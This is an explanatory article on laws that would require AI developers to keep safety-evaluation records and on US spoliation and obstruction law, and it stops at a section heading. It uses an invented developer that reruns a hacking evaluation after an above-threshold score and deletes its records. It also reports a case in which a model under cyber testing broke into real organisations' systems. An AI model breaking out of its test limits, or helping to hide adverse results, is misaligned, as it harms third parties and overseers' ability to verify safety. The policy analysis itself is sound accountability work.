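# Mandatory retention of AI safety evaluation records and penalties for destroying them

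## Which AI safety records are at issue, and why might a developer delete them?

AI safety records are the documents and data a company produces when it tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and when it responds to harm caused by a model. Most of the policy debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several US statutes set the threshold for these models at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Before releasing a model, these companies run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. They then publish some of the results in a model report, which many of them call a system card.

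The published report contains only a small part of the records from a safety evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests because model reports often lack basic details of method. Its checklist asks for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, how graders scored the answers, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. An outsider who wants such details later usually has to get them from the developer's files, if they still exist. The proposal would therefore legally require developers to keep those files, especially the unfavourable ones, and punish anyone who destroys them.

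### One evaluation, from plan to summary

Calder, an invented developer, wants to release a model called Calder 3 and needs to know whether the model could carry out serious cyberattacks. Calder's safety policy requires extra safeguards once a model can solve, at least half the time, hacking problems that would take a human expert eight hours. This threshold comes from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR based the template mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

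The work starts with a test plan, which lists the tasks, the model's tools, the scoring method and the score that would cross the threshold. Calder's engineers choose 70 tasks, 20 of them in the eight-hour class, and allow ten attempts at each, or 700 attempts per model. That is a realistic size. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes nine models making ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, for a total of 6,390 attempts. Many of the transcripts are more than 10,000 words long.

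Calder also has to record an exact identifier for the model version, because developers revise a model many times before release and an evaluation tests one version, with particular safeguards on or off. Ideally, Calder stores a copy of that version's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

When the test runs in March, the software writes a transcript of every attempt, a full record of what the model received, what it produced, which tools it used and how it scored. According to *Log Files*, the UK AI Security Institute's manual for the logs of its Inspect testing software, Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes. If someone later corrects a score with the editing function, the log keeps the old value and can also hold the editor's name and reason.

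The next records are the scores, with Calder 3 succeeding in 108 of its 200 attempts at the hardest tasks, or 54%, which is above the 50% threshold. Two reviewers read the transcripts and write notes. One finds that in 20 of the successes the answer was in a file the model could open, and she counts all 20 as failures, which lowers the rate to 44%. Her colleague thinks the model had already broken in properly in 12 of those cases, so he counts only the other eight as failures, which puts the rate exactly at the threshold.

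In the messages that follow, the head of testing warns the product team that the model may have crossed the threshold, and a manager asks for a new run. In May the engineers repair the faulty tasks and run all 70 again on a later version that Calder has trained to refuse hacking requests. That version succeeds in 62 of 200 attempts, or 31%. An executive signs the release decision, a memo explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. (METR's template asks for these reasons, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.) The published summary is one sentence: Calder 3 solved 31% of the hardest tasks, below the company's threshold of 50%.

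### Red-teaming and incidents

Red-teaming produces messier records. Testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, often without a fixed list of tasks. The records include the testers' instructions and level of access, their attempts, the attacks that worked, a severity rating for each one, and the results of a retest after the repair. One safeguard in METR's template is a check that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for every kind of request. The public may see only a one-line summary of that testing.

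An incident log is a record of an event in which a model caused harm, escaped its limits or was misused. Staff usually start the log after an alert or a complaint and add to it as they investigate. METR's list of contents includes the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the company's response, and a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs, the outputs and the safeguards that failed. The list also includes patterns in monitoring data, such as near misses.

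Evaluation transcripts can become evidence of an incident months after the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a July 2026 review of 141,006 test runs uncovered three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest case was from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

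### "Negative" and adverse results

An "adverse result" is a test result unfavourable to the developer, such as a high score on a hacking test or a low score on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The term is clearer than "negative result", which people often use for bad test results, because in medicine and statistics a negative result means that the test found nothing. In that sense, Calder's 31% is a negative result but good news for the company, while the 54% from March is a positive result and bad news.

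Records matter just as much when results show no danger. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell why a model scored low. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have done enough to draw it out or tested the safeguards hard enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, adds the question of whether the developer tested earlier versions and did not report the results. It refers to "file-drawer" risks, named after the studies that researchers leave unpublished in a drawer when the results disappoint them.

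A rule that covers only adverse results also requires someone to decide which results are adverse. Calder's March run is adverse at 54% or 50% and reassuring at 44%. Under such a rule, the company itself would decide, and it has a strong incentive to choose 44%.

### To test, to record, to keep, to disclose

People tend to confuse four duties. A duty to test requires a developer to carry out the evaluation, a duty to record requires it to write down what happened, a duty to keep requires it to retain that record, and a duty to disclose requires it to show the record to a regulator or the public. A developer can meet some of these duties and fail others. If Calder never tests for hacking ability, it has nothing to keep. If its managers discuss the March score only by telephone, the evaluation file may be complete and still not show who knew about it. Calder could also keep every transcript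 for ten years without letting any outsider see them, or publish an accurate sentence in its model report and delete all the records supporting it.

Legislators have paid more attention to other safety duties than to record retention. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine US state bills, international codes and industry proposals up to June 2026. It found four measures in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Only some include record retention.

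METR's template includes all four duties. The developer evaluates its model and documents how it ran and scored the tests. It keeps a detailed description of the evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and incident documents for at least five. Regulators receive the full report, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the public gets a summary. A detailed description contains much less than 700 transcripts, though. The developer also promises regulators a larger random sample if they ask for one later, which it could not supply from the original run if it had deleted the transcripts.

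A duty to keep records can take two different legal forms. A retention duty is a standing duty to keep a class of records for a set time, whether or not any dispute exists. A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records because a lawsuit or investigation is under way or expected. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), a guide from a US legal research institute, describes the hold as a step to "suspend the normal disposition of information". The duty to preserve records begins when an organisation reasonably anticipates litigation. In a separate guideline, the Sedona Conference advises that the organisation should be able to lift the hold and return to its ordinary deletion schedule when that duty ends.

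In practice, they differ in timing. Suppose Calder's systems erase transcripts after 90 days, and nobody expects a lawsuit until a criminal group uses Calder 3 against a hospital two years later. By then there are no transcripts left to preserve. The main US federal rule on lost electronic evidence would not help either. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that the rule does not cover information lost before a duty to preserve began. A ten-year retention duty would have covered the transcripts from the day Calder made them.

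However, a retention duty does not automatically help the hospital in court. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, statutes, regulations and even a company's own retention rules can create duties to preserve records, but such a duty does not by itself mean that the company owed it to its opponent in a particular lawsuit. A legislature that wants developers to keep records and also wants litigants to be able to rely on that duty has to provide for both.

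### Why developers delete

Developers often delete records for innocent reasons, usually cost. A single Inspect log can reach several gigabytes, and to save space the software by default keeps the raw exchange with the model only for the first few calls and for errors. Storage is now less of a reason to delete transcripts, since the UK AI Security Institute reports that newer storage methods shrink the logs of typical agent tests about tenfold. Those methods do less to reduce the staff time that preservation takes. In a note quoted by the Sedona Conference, the officials who drafted the US rule on lost evidence warned that aggressive preservation "can be extremely costly".

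Privacy is a better reason to delete records, at least for incident logs, which may contain real people's conversations. Under METR's template, outside evaluators who come across sensitive user data are expected to delete it as soon as they legally can. Other records are lost in routine cleanup. By default, Inspect saves its logs in a subfolder of the engineer's working directory, so an engineer who deletes an old project may delete the logs too.

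A developer might also delete records for security reasons, since the transcript of a successful attack shows others how to carry it out. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to leave such details out of public reports and show them to an independent third party, which works only if the developer still has them. Stored model weights can also be stolen. Under METR's template, a developer must heavily protect the weights of a leading model until it securely deletes or openly releases them, so a company that does not want to publish an old test version can stop paying for that protection only by deleting it.

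The self-interested reasons are liability, regulation and reputation. If the hospital sues, it will want to prove that Calder knew what the model could do, and the March transcripts and the messages about them are the best proof available. A regulator might ask why the May run replaced the March one. Because of the 54% figure, Calder could also have to check users' identities, monitor for criminal use and tighten security, all of which cost money and may delay a release. Regulators have already shown interest in such records. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios story, that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents.

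On reputation, McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They offer the case as a warning from another industry, but it is not evidence that AI developers have done the same.

A developer may have several motives for the same deletion policy. A 90-day limit on chat messages saves storage and protects employees' privacy, but it can also delete conversations about safety evaluations before anyone outside the company can ask for them. Outsiders often can't tell whether the company meant to hide evidence, because the messages that would reveal its motive were deleted too.

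### When only the summary survives

Suppose Calder has deleted everything except its published sentence, which is true, and an investigator arrives after the attack on the hospital. She cannot discover that a March run took place or that it produced 54%. She cannot establish which version Calder tested in May, or whether it was the version Calder sold. She also cannot separate the 138 failed attempts into those where the model could not do the task and those where it refused. That distinction matters because a criminal with a working jailbreak gets past the refusals and can use the model's full ability.

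She cannot check the scoring either, and scoring errors can be large. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined two public rankings of AI agents from their stored files, without rerunning any agent. On one of them, a general-purpose agent trailed a purpose-built rival by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks because of a fault in the grading software. The software scored an attempt only if the conversation ended in a particular way, so it graded 51% of the general agent's attempts and 98% of the rival's. The rest were archived as failures. When Liu graded those attempts under the same rule, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

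Liu found four errors in the two rankings, affecting grading, cost accounting, logging and the rescoring of old files. None was detectable from the score alone, and Liu found each only by recalculating from lower-level records. The rankings measure agents' usefulness rather than their danger, but in a hacking test the same grading error would make a model look safer than it is, because every ungraded success would count as a failure.

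A percentage alone also doesn't show who or what did the grading. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that an AI judge passed 92.3% of the attempts that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, so the figure is a poor guide to current graders. But it shows how much two scoring methods can differ on the same attempts, and readers can't tell from Calder's sentence which method produced the 31%.

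Finally, the investigator cannot establish what the people in charge knew. The executive who signed the release may have seen 54%, 50%, 44% or only the figure from May, and the memo and messages that would show which are gone. If the March test was faulty, Calder has also lost its best defence, the transcripts of the 20 disputed successes, and can offer only its word.

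## When must a company preserve evidence for a lawsuit, and what happens if it does not?

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it is in a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one. Losing or destroying that evidence is called spoliation, and the judge can respond with anything from an order to pay the other side's costs to a ruling that ends the case. Lawyers argue most about the adverse inference, in which a court allows or requires the assumption that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

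Judges developed these rules in disputes over cars, office emails and police videos, and the same rules would cover an AI developer's transcripts. But the rules are meant to protect a particular lawsuit, so whether a company had to keep a record depends largely on when that lawsuit became foreseeable.

### When the duty begins

The duty applies to both sides and can begin years before anyone sues. In November 1994 Mark Silvestri crashed his landlady's Chevrolet into a utility pole. The airbag did not inflate, and he suffered permanent facial injuries. His parents hired a lawyer, who hired two experts to examine the car. One of them told the lawyer, "General Motors needs to see the car", but nobody contacted the company. The car sat unrepaired for more than three months before the owner's insurer sold it to a repair shop, which fixed it and resold it. General Motors learned of the crash almost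 three years after it happened, when Silvestri sued, and later found the car in Quebec.

In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp*, a federal appeals court held that the duty also applies before a lawsuit, once a party expects one and should realise that the evidence could matter (Niemeyer, 2001). Silvestri had never owned the car, but the court said that someone who can't preserve evidence himself must at least warn the other side. It upheld the dismissal of his whole case, relying mainly on the harm to General Motors because it couldn't tell whether his lawyer had acted deliberately or carelessly. The company needed measurements from several points on the crushed front end to show that the airbag had worked properly, but Silvestri's experts had taken only one and had not written it down. One judge agreed that Silvestri had broken the duty but thought dismissal excessive, because General Motors'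 own expert had said he had enough information to form his opinions.

For a large company, a court must also decide which employees' expectation of a lawsuit triggers the duty to preserve evidence. Laura Zubulake, a trader at the bank UBS, filed a discrimination charge with a federal agency in August 2001 and sued in February 2002. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Scheindlin (2003), a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled that the bank's duty had begun in April 2001. By then Zubulake's colleagues were labelling emails about her as privileged legal communications, although no lawyer had received them, and her supervisor later admitted that a lawsuit had been in the back of his mind. Scheindlin noted that one or two employees' worry about a lawsuit does not normally create a duty for a whole firm, but almost everyone who dealt with Zubulake at UBS had expected her to sue.

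It is unclear how this would apply to a frontier developer. Red-teamers routinely write about ways a model could hurt people, and some will mention lawsuits. On Scheindlin's reasoning, a few such messages probably would not oblige the company to keep every transcript, but a letter from an injured user probably would oblige it to keep the relevant ones. Many situations fall between these two, and a judge decides them years later, with hindsight.

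### What a legal hold requires

Once the duty begins, the company must issue a legal hold. It must keep one copy of each relevant document that exists at that point or that it creates later. Scheindlin did not require companies to keep everything, because she thought that would cripple large companies that are almost always in litigation. The duty centres on the "key players", the employees likely to have relevant information. Backup tapes kept only for disaster recovery are usually exempt, unless the company can tell which tapes hold the key players' files and has no other copy of them.

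In a lawsuit over an AI model, the key players would probably include the people who ran the safety evaluations and the executive who approved the release. The hold would cover their messages as well as the transcripts.

The UBS case shows how a hold can fail. The bank's lawyers told staff several times to keep everything about Zubulake, but they deleted emails anyway. By 2003 six backup tapes and part of a seventh had also disappeared, some of them in breach of the bank's own three-year retention policy. Scheindlin still refused an adverse inference. Zubulake had picked out the 68 most relevant emails from a restored sample, and none of them tied her supervisor's dislike of her to her sex, so there was little reason to think the missing ones would. Scheindlin ordered UBS only to pay for questioning several witnesses again.

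Those interviews revealed that UBS had deleted more emails and had kept others but never handed them over. In 2004, Judge Scheindlin of the Southern District of New York found that UBS had wilfully destroyed evidence. She ordered an adverse inference instruction and made the bank pay costs. In 2005, a jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

The 2004 ruling also said that after issuing a hold, lawyers must speak directly to the key players, learn how each one stores files, secure the relevant backups and check that people comply. UBS's lawyers never gave the hold instruction to a senior human resources employee who was closely involved in Zubulake's dismissal. They knew that another employee kept her Zubulake files in an "archive" but never asked what she meant, and it turned out to be an ordinary folder on her computer.

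A judge can also order a company to preserve specific data, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in 2025. Without such an order, the company and its lawyers decide which data to preserve, and the other side usually learns of their mistakes only after the data is gone.

### Rule 37(e), test by test

Since December 2015, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed lost electronic evidence in federal courts. A judge first has to answer three questions:

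1. Should the party have preserved the information for this lawsuit? The rule creates no duty of its own. As Grimm (2015), a federal judge, explained when it took effect, it leaves in place the duty that judges had already developed in cases such as *Silvestri* and *Zubulake*.
2. Did the party lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps? If a company runs a careful hold and a server fails anyway, it has not broken the rule.
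3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace? If a backup holds the same transcripts, the company can hand those over.

The judge can impose a penalty under the rule only if the answer to all three questions is yes, and there are then two ways to do so.

The first applies if the loss caused prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's case. The judge may then order "measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge might let the jury hear about the loss, bar the company from using related evidence, or make it pay for extra witness interviews, as UBS had to.

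The second route requires "intent to deprive", meaning that the party lost the information in order to keep it from its opponent. The judge must find this intent before presuming that the evidence was unfavourable, giving the jury an adverse inference instruction, dismissing the case or entering judgment against the party. In *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025), the federal court in Brooklyn (E.D.N.Y.) treated intent as a separate step that a judge considers whether or not the loss caused prejudice.

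Intent to deprive is hard to prove. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using a taser on him twice while he lay face down. The taser made a video each time it fired. The officer who used it had seen only the second video and testified that the first "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend had seen another officer at the station with a USB drive and heard that officer say it showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did. The trial judge refused an adverse inference because there was no clear evidence that the first video had ever existed, and the officers had never hidden that they fired twice.

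In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed with the trial judge. It held that courts can impose the harshest measures only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Negligence, or even knowing destruction, is not enough. The court rejected a stricter standard of proof that some trial judges had used, so the person asking for the penalty has to show only that intent is more likely than not. It acknowledged that proof of intent is often circumstantial.

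An AI developer could therefore knowingly delete transcripts to save storage after its duty to preserve them had begun, and still avoid an adverse inference. A court could impose the milder measures if the other side showed prejudice.

### Negligence or intent?

Before 2015, the law was harsher in much of the country. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), the Second Circuit allowed an adverse inference for ordinary negligence, and Scheindlin applied that standard to UBS. According to *Rule 37(e)*, several other federal appeals courts also accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, while the rest did not. The 2015 rule settled the disagreement for electronic evidence.

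The two standards assume different purposes for an adverse inference. *Residential Funding* treated it as a way to allocate risk. *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, recounts the court's reasoning that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. The committee that drafted the 2015 rule treated the inference as a conclusion drawn from a party's behaviour. People who destroy evidence on purpose usually do so because it would hurt their case, but evidence lost by accident might have helped or hurt them.

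The committee is right that a jury can't infer what was on a server from the fact that it crashed. But somebody still has to bear the loss of evidence, and when an injured user sues an AI developer, the developer alone made the records, stored them and set the deletion schedule. Under the 2015 rule, the user has to prove what the developer intended, often without the messages that would show it.

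The Second Circuit still applies the older standard to paper records. In March 2014, a scrap-metal company in upstate New York had 23,020 pounds of documents shredded during a long dispute with the state over contaminated soil. It later sued its former customers for a share of the cleanup costs. Their lawyers discovered the shredding only because they found an invoice for it while searching hundreds of boxes in a storage room. The company had never issued a legal hold and had no list of what it had destroyed. In July 2025, the Second Circuit upheld a finding of gross negligence in *ELG Utica Alloys, Inc. v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp.*, and the company owed a $300,000 penalty that the parties had agreed on in advance. Gross negligence would not have been enough for an adverse inference if the documents had been electronic, as nearly all AI safety records are.

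Some state courts follow rules closer to the old federal one. The New York Appellate Digest's *The incident in which plaintiff was injured by broken glass* (2026) summarises an appeal over a negligently erased video. The plaintiff said that the glass in a door broke when the door was pulled, but a security company employee who had watched the video said that the plaintiff punched the glass. The appeals court thought it too severe to bar all testimony about the video, but it allowed an adverse inference instruction without proof of intent. Someone harmed by an AI product may therefore do better in a New York state court than in a federal court there, if the rules on jurisdiction allow a choice.

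### Google's deleted chats

A recent dispute over deleted company records concerns Google's internal chat system, which deleted one-on-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on a "history" setting. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Google in 2020 over the rules of its Play Store. According to the law firm Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store* (2023), Google then preserved one-on-one chats where the employee had already turned history on. For the rest, it relied on employees under the legal hold to decide which chats mattered and change the setting themselves.

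Google argued that this was reasonable. Benjamin Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes its argument that Rule 37(e) "does not call for perfection". Google also argued that the plaintiffs had shown no prejudice because they already had a huge collection of emails, contracts and strategy documents. Judge James Donato was unconvinced. At a hearing in January 2023, he said that Google had "left the preservation of chats to the discretion of each individual" under the hold and had never monitored what they did. After hearing witnesses, he found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business messages. He recalled this finding in a 2024 order of the federal court for the Northern District of California.

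N.D. Cal.'s *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) were ready for the morning of 11 December 2023, and The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell the jury* (2023) published the key passage. Judge Donato told jurors they had seen evidence of deletion "with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that they "may infer" the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google. This was the milder kind of adverse inference, because the jurors were free to ignore it. They found for Epic the same day. The verdict does not show how much the missing chats mattered, because the jury had also heard weeks of other evidence.

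The US Justice Department made a similar accusation in its own case over Google's search business. It told the court that Google had deleted chats every 24 hours throughout the investigation that preceded the lawsuit, and had continued until 8 February 2023, more than two years after the government sued. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly, but he imposed no penalty for the deleted chats because a penalty would not have changed his decision on liability. He warned that Google might not avoid a penalty in a future case.

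In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema did much the same in the government's case over Google's advertising technology. She wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but saw no need for an adverse inference because she too had found Google liable on the evidence that survived. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* includes her remark in an index of disputes over Google's record-keeping. Texas and other states, which are suing Google separately over advertising, alleged in July 2024 that the deletions were "no accident".

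The chat policy was essentially the same in all these cases, so the outcomes differed mostly because of procedure. Donato had to decide before the verdict what to tell a jury. Mehta and Brinkema decided liability without juries, and the surviving documents had already persuaded them, so an adverse inference would have added nothing. Under Rule 37(e), a judge "may" impose the harsher measures, so even a party that proves intent is not entitled to them.

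This is a weakness if the aim is to deter deletion. A judge may see no need to punish the loss when the surviving evidence is strong, but when it is weak, the other side has less to prove intent with, even though it badly needs the inference. Epic got its jury instruction because Donato held a long inquiry into the chats before trial, and because Google's default setting and its instructions to staff were on record.

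### Does breaking a retention rule count as spoliation?

Suppose a statute required developers to keep transcripts for five years, and a developer deleted them after two months. An injured user would want to use that breach in her lawsuit, even if no lawsuit was foreseeable when the developer deleted the transcripts.

The most helpful precedent for her is *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001). Robert Byrnie applied for a job as an art teacher at a Connecticut high school, did not get it, and sued for discrimination. The school had destroyed records of the selection process, although a federal regulation required it to keep hiring records for two years. The Second Circuit held that such a regulation can create a duty to preserve for the purposes of an adverse inference, even when litigation is not reasonably foreseeable, provided that the person asking for the inference belongs to the class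 the regulation was meant to protect. Byrnie did, because regulators wanted hiring records kept partly so that rejected applicants could prove discrimination.

A user harmed by an AI model could make the same argument if the retention statute was written to protect the public, but would have a harder time if it was written only to help a regulator supervise developers.

*Byrnie* is also older than the current Rule 37(e). The 2015 committee note allows courts to consider a separate legal requirement to keep records, but states that breaking one does not by itself prove that a party's efforts to preserve evidence for a particular case were unreasonable. The rule also applies to lost electronic information only if the party should have preserved it "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation". On a plain reading, a developer that broke a retention statute when no lawsuit was in sight would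 not face sanctions under the rule. *Byrnie* is therefore safest as authority for paper records, which AI developers hardly use.

Congress could fix this with a retention statute that allows injured people to rely on it and specifies what a court should presume if the records are gone. A state legislature could do the same for its own courts, but it would have less control over federal ones because, according to the committee note to Rule 37(e), state law cannot determine when a federal judge may impose the rule's measures for lost electronic evidence.

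The user usually cannot sue over the destruction itself either. Niemeyer wrote in *Silvestri* that spoliation leads to penalties within a lawsuit and is not a separate claim. A few states recognise such a claim, and the committee note leaves them free to. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, does not. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a boy injured by lack of oxygen during birth tried to sue the hospital for intentionally destroying records, including the fetal monitor strips. The California Supreme Court refused to allow such claims where the victim knew, or should have known, about the destruction before the original case was decided. It reasoned that courts could already impose penalties in the original case, that a jury in a second case could only guess what the lost evidence would have proved, and that such claims would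 lead to endless litigation. A year later it also refused to allow claims against outsiders who destroy evidence, which would presumably include an outside company that tests AI models.

### A deletion in March, an injury in June, a lawsuit in September

Calder, the invented developer, also sells a chatbot. In January its red-teamers find that after a long conversation the chatbot will recommend dangerous doses of common medicines. They save the transcripts, message each other about them, and write a short summary. On 10 March an automatic schedule deletes the transcripts. On 14 June a user takes a dose the chatbot recommended and ends up in intensive care. Her family writes to Calder on 20 June, and she sues in federal court on 15 September.

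The transcripts would have been her best evidence, but she probably gets nothing for their loss. In March nobody had been hurt or had complained, so Calder had no particular lawsuit to anticipate. It therefore had no duty to preserve the transcripts, and the judge's analysis under Rule 37(e) ends there. A New York state court would probably reach the same result, because its more generous approach to negligence helps only when there was a duty to preserve.

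The case would be different if a manager had written in February, "Someone is going to get hurt and sue us, so clear those transcripts out." That message would be strong evidence of intent and would help show that Calder anticipated litigation. Calder's lawyers would answer that a vague fear of being sued someday is not enough, and a judge might agree. If Calder had deleted the transcripts to obstruct a federal investigation, it could face criminal charges whether or not anyone sued.

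Calder's duty is much clearer from 20 June, because the family's letter should lead it to expect a lawsuit. It has to suspend deletion and keep whatever is left, including the summary, the messages and any backup of the transcripts. If it still has the weights of the January version, it should keep those too. The user's experts could then run similar tests, although new tests would not show what Calder knew in January.

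Suppose that Calder's chat system erases messages after 180 days and nobody turns off the deletion. The January messages disappear in July. Calder had a duty to keep them, took no reasonable steps to do so and cannot replace them. If the user shows that the loss damages her case, the judge can let her tell the jury about it and make Calder pay some of her costs. In federal court, she gets an adverse inference only if she proves that Calder let the messages be erased in order to keep them from her, not that everyone simply forgot. An email from a manager telling the IT department to leave the 180-day limit alone, sent the day after the family's letter arrived, might be enough to prove this.

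Even if the transcripts are gone, the user's lawyers can still ask Calder about its testing and may find the summary, as the scrap-metal company's opponents found the invoice. If the summary is gone too, they face Hoffer's problem of proving that the missing evidence existed. If her family cannot find a lawyer willing to take the case without that evidence, there will be no lawsuit, and no judge will ask what happened to the transcripts.

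## When is destroying company records a crime?

In the United States, destroying company records is a federal crime mainly when someone does it to obstruct a government investigation or an official proceeding. It can be a crime even if no one has filed a lawsuit and no investigation has started. But a prosecutor has to prove the person's purpose beyond reasonable doubt, so the same deletion can be a felony or routine file cleanup, depending on why the person did it. Congress wrote the main offences in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded its files on the energy company Enron.

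### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Andersen audited Enron's accounts. It assigned more than 100 accountants to the work and billed Enron about $58 million in 2000. It also had reason to fear the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In June 2001 Andersen had paid a record $7 million fine over its audits of another client, and the SEC had ordered it not to break the securities laws again.

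Andersen's document policy required auditors to keep the papers that supported their final opinion and to destroy everything else, including drafts and handwritten notes, when the audit ended. Most staff ignored it. The policy also banned destroying related material once litigation was threatened, and gave SEC investigations as an example.

The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* gives the prosecution's account of events in the autumn of 2001. On 8 October, as problems with Enron's accounts emerged, Andersen contacted an outside law firm about possible litigation. The next day Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer at Andersen, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". On 10 October a partner, Michael Odom, urged staff to follow the document policy. He told them that if they destroyed a file in the normal course and somebody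 sued the next day, "that's great", because whatever "might have been of interest to somebody is gone and irretrievable". Two days later Temple logged Enron in the firm's computer system as a government investigation. Within minutes she emailed Odom to suggest that he remind the Enron team about the policy.

On 19 October Andersen received a copy of a letter in which the SEC asked Enron for documents. Four days later David Duncan, who led the Enron team, called an urgent, compulsory meeting and told everyone to comply with the policy. Staff shredded paper on site, sent more to the main office for bulk shredding, and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, at least three times the usual number. They continued until 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen, when Duncan's assistant sent the team an email headed "Stop the Shredding".

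At the time, section 1512(b) of the federal criminal code made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" someone else to destroy documents needed for an official proceeding. It did not cover a person who destroyed them alone, whom the Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002) calls the "individual shredder". Another statute did cover that person, but only if a proceeding was already pending. Prosecutors therefore charged the firm with corruptly persuading its own employees. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and the judge fined it $500,000 and put it on probation for five years.

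The fine was tiny compared with Enron's fees, but the case essentially drove Andersen out of business, according to NACDL's *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States*, a case summary by an association of criminal defence lawyers that supported the firm's appeal. The association also argued that the conviction rested entirely on one in-house lawyer's edits to one memo, which would mean it did not rest on the shredding for which the case is famous.

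In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the firm's conviction because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions. The Court held that only people who are conscious of doing wrong can "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others. The judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. She had also dropped "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and let jurors convict if the firm meant to "impede" the government's fact-finding. The justices pointed out that anyone who innocently advises another person to withhold information impedes the government in that sense.

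The instructions also let jurors convict without finding a link, which lawyers call a nexus, between the destruction and a particular proceeding. The justices held that the proceeding need not have begun, but the person urging others to shred must have one in mind.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without clearing Andersen, and a properly instructed jury might well have convicted the firm. Temple had predicted an investigation in writing, and the policy she told people to follow banned destruction in that situation. The government chose not to try the firm again because it barely existed any more. Companies still rely on the Court's statement that, under ordinary circumstances, a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid retention policy, even if the company adopted the policy partly to keep information from the government. An AI developer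 that deletes its test transcripts after 90 days would cite that statement first in its defense.

### The offences Congress added

By then Congress had changed the law through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which added three relevant offences. Their wording is in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* and the Justice Department's field guidance.

| | Section 1519 | Section 1520 | Section 1512(c)(1) |
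|---|---|---|---|
| Who can commit it | Anyone | Accountants who audit companies that issue securities | Anyone |
| Conduct | Destroying, altering, concealing or falsifying a record, document or tangible object | Failing to keep audit papers for the required time | Destroying, altering or concealing a record, document or other object, or trying to |
| State of mind | Knowing conduct, with intent to obstruct or influence | Knowing and wilful violation | Corrupt conduct, with intent to keep the object from being used, or used intact, in a proceeding |
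| Government business affected | Any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, or a bankruptcy | None needed | An official proceeding |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Section 1519 is the broadest record-destruction offence. Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote it, wanted to remove the technical limits that had made the older offences hard to use. His *Section-by-Section Analysis and Discussion of the Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act* (Leahy, 2002) says that prosecutors would not have to tie the destruction to a pending or imminent proceeding, and that an informal inquiry would count as much as a formal one. An early Senate version of the bill set the maximum sentence at five years, which Congress (2002) later raised.

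Section 1520, by contrast, makes it a crime for an auditor to wilfully fail to keep the required papers, even if no investigation is in sight and nobody wants to obstruct one. Leahy expected the SEC's rules under this section to cover material that "casts doubt" on an audit's conclusions as well as material that supports them. Andersen's policy had been to destroy almost everything that did not support the final opinion. Leahy wanted the rule because investigators and victims need the records to find out whether anyone broke the law.

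That is the closest model in US criminal law for a duty to keep adverse AI results. But it does not apply to AI developers, so a prosecutor has to charge a developer who deletes a safety evaluation with an obstruction offence and prove intent.

### "In relation to or contemplation of"

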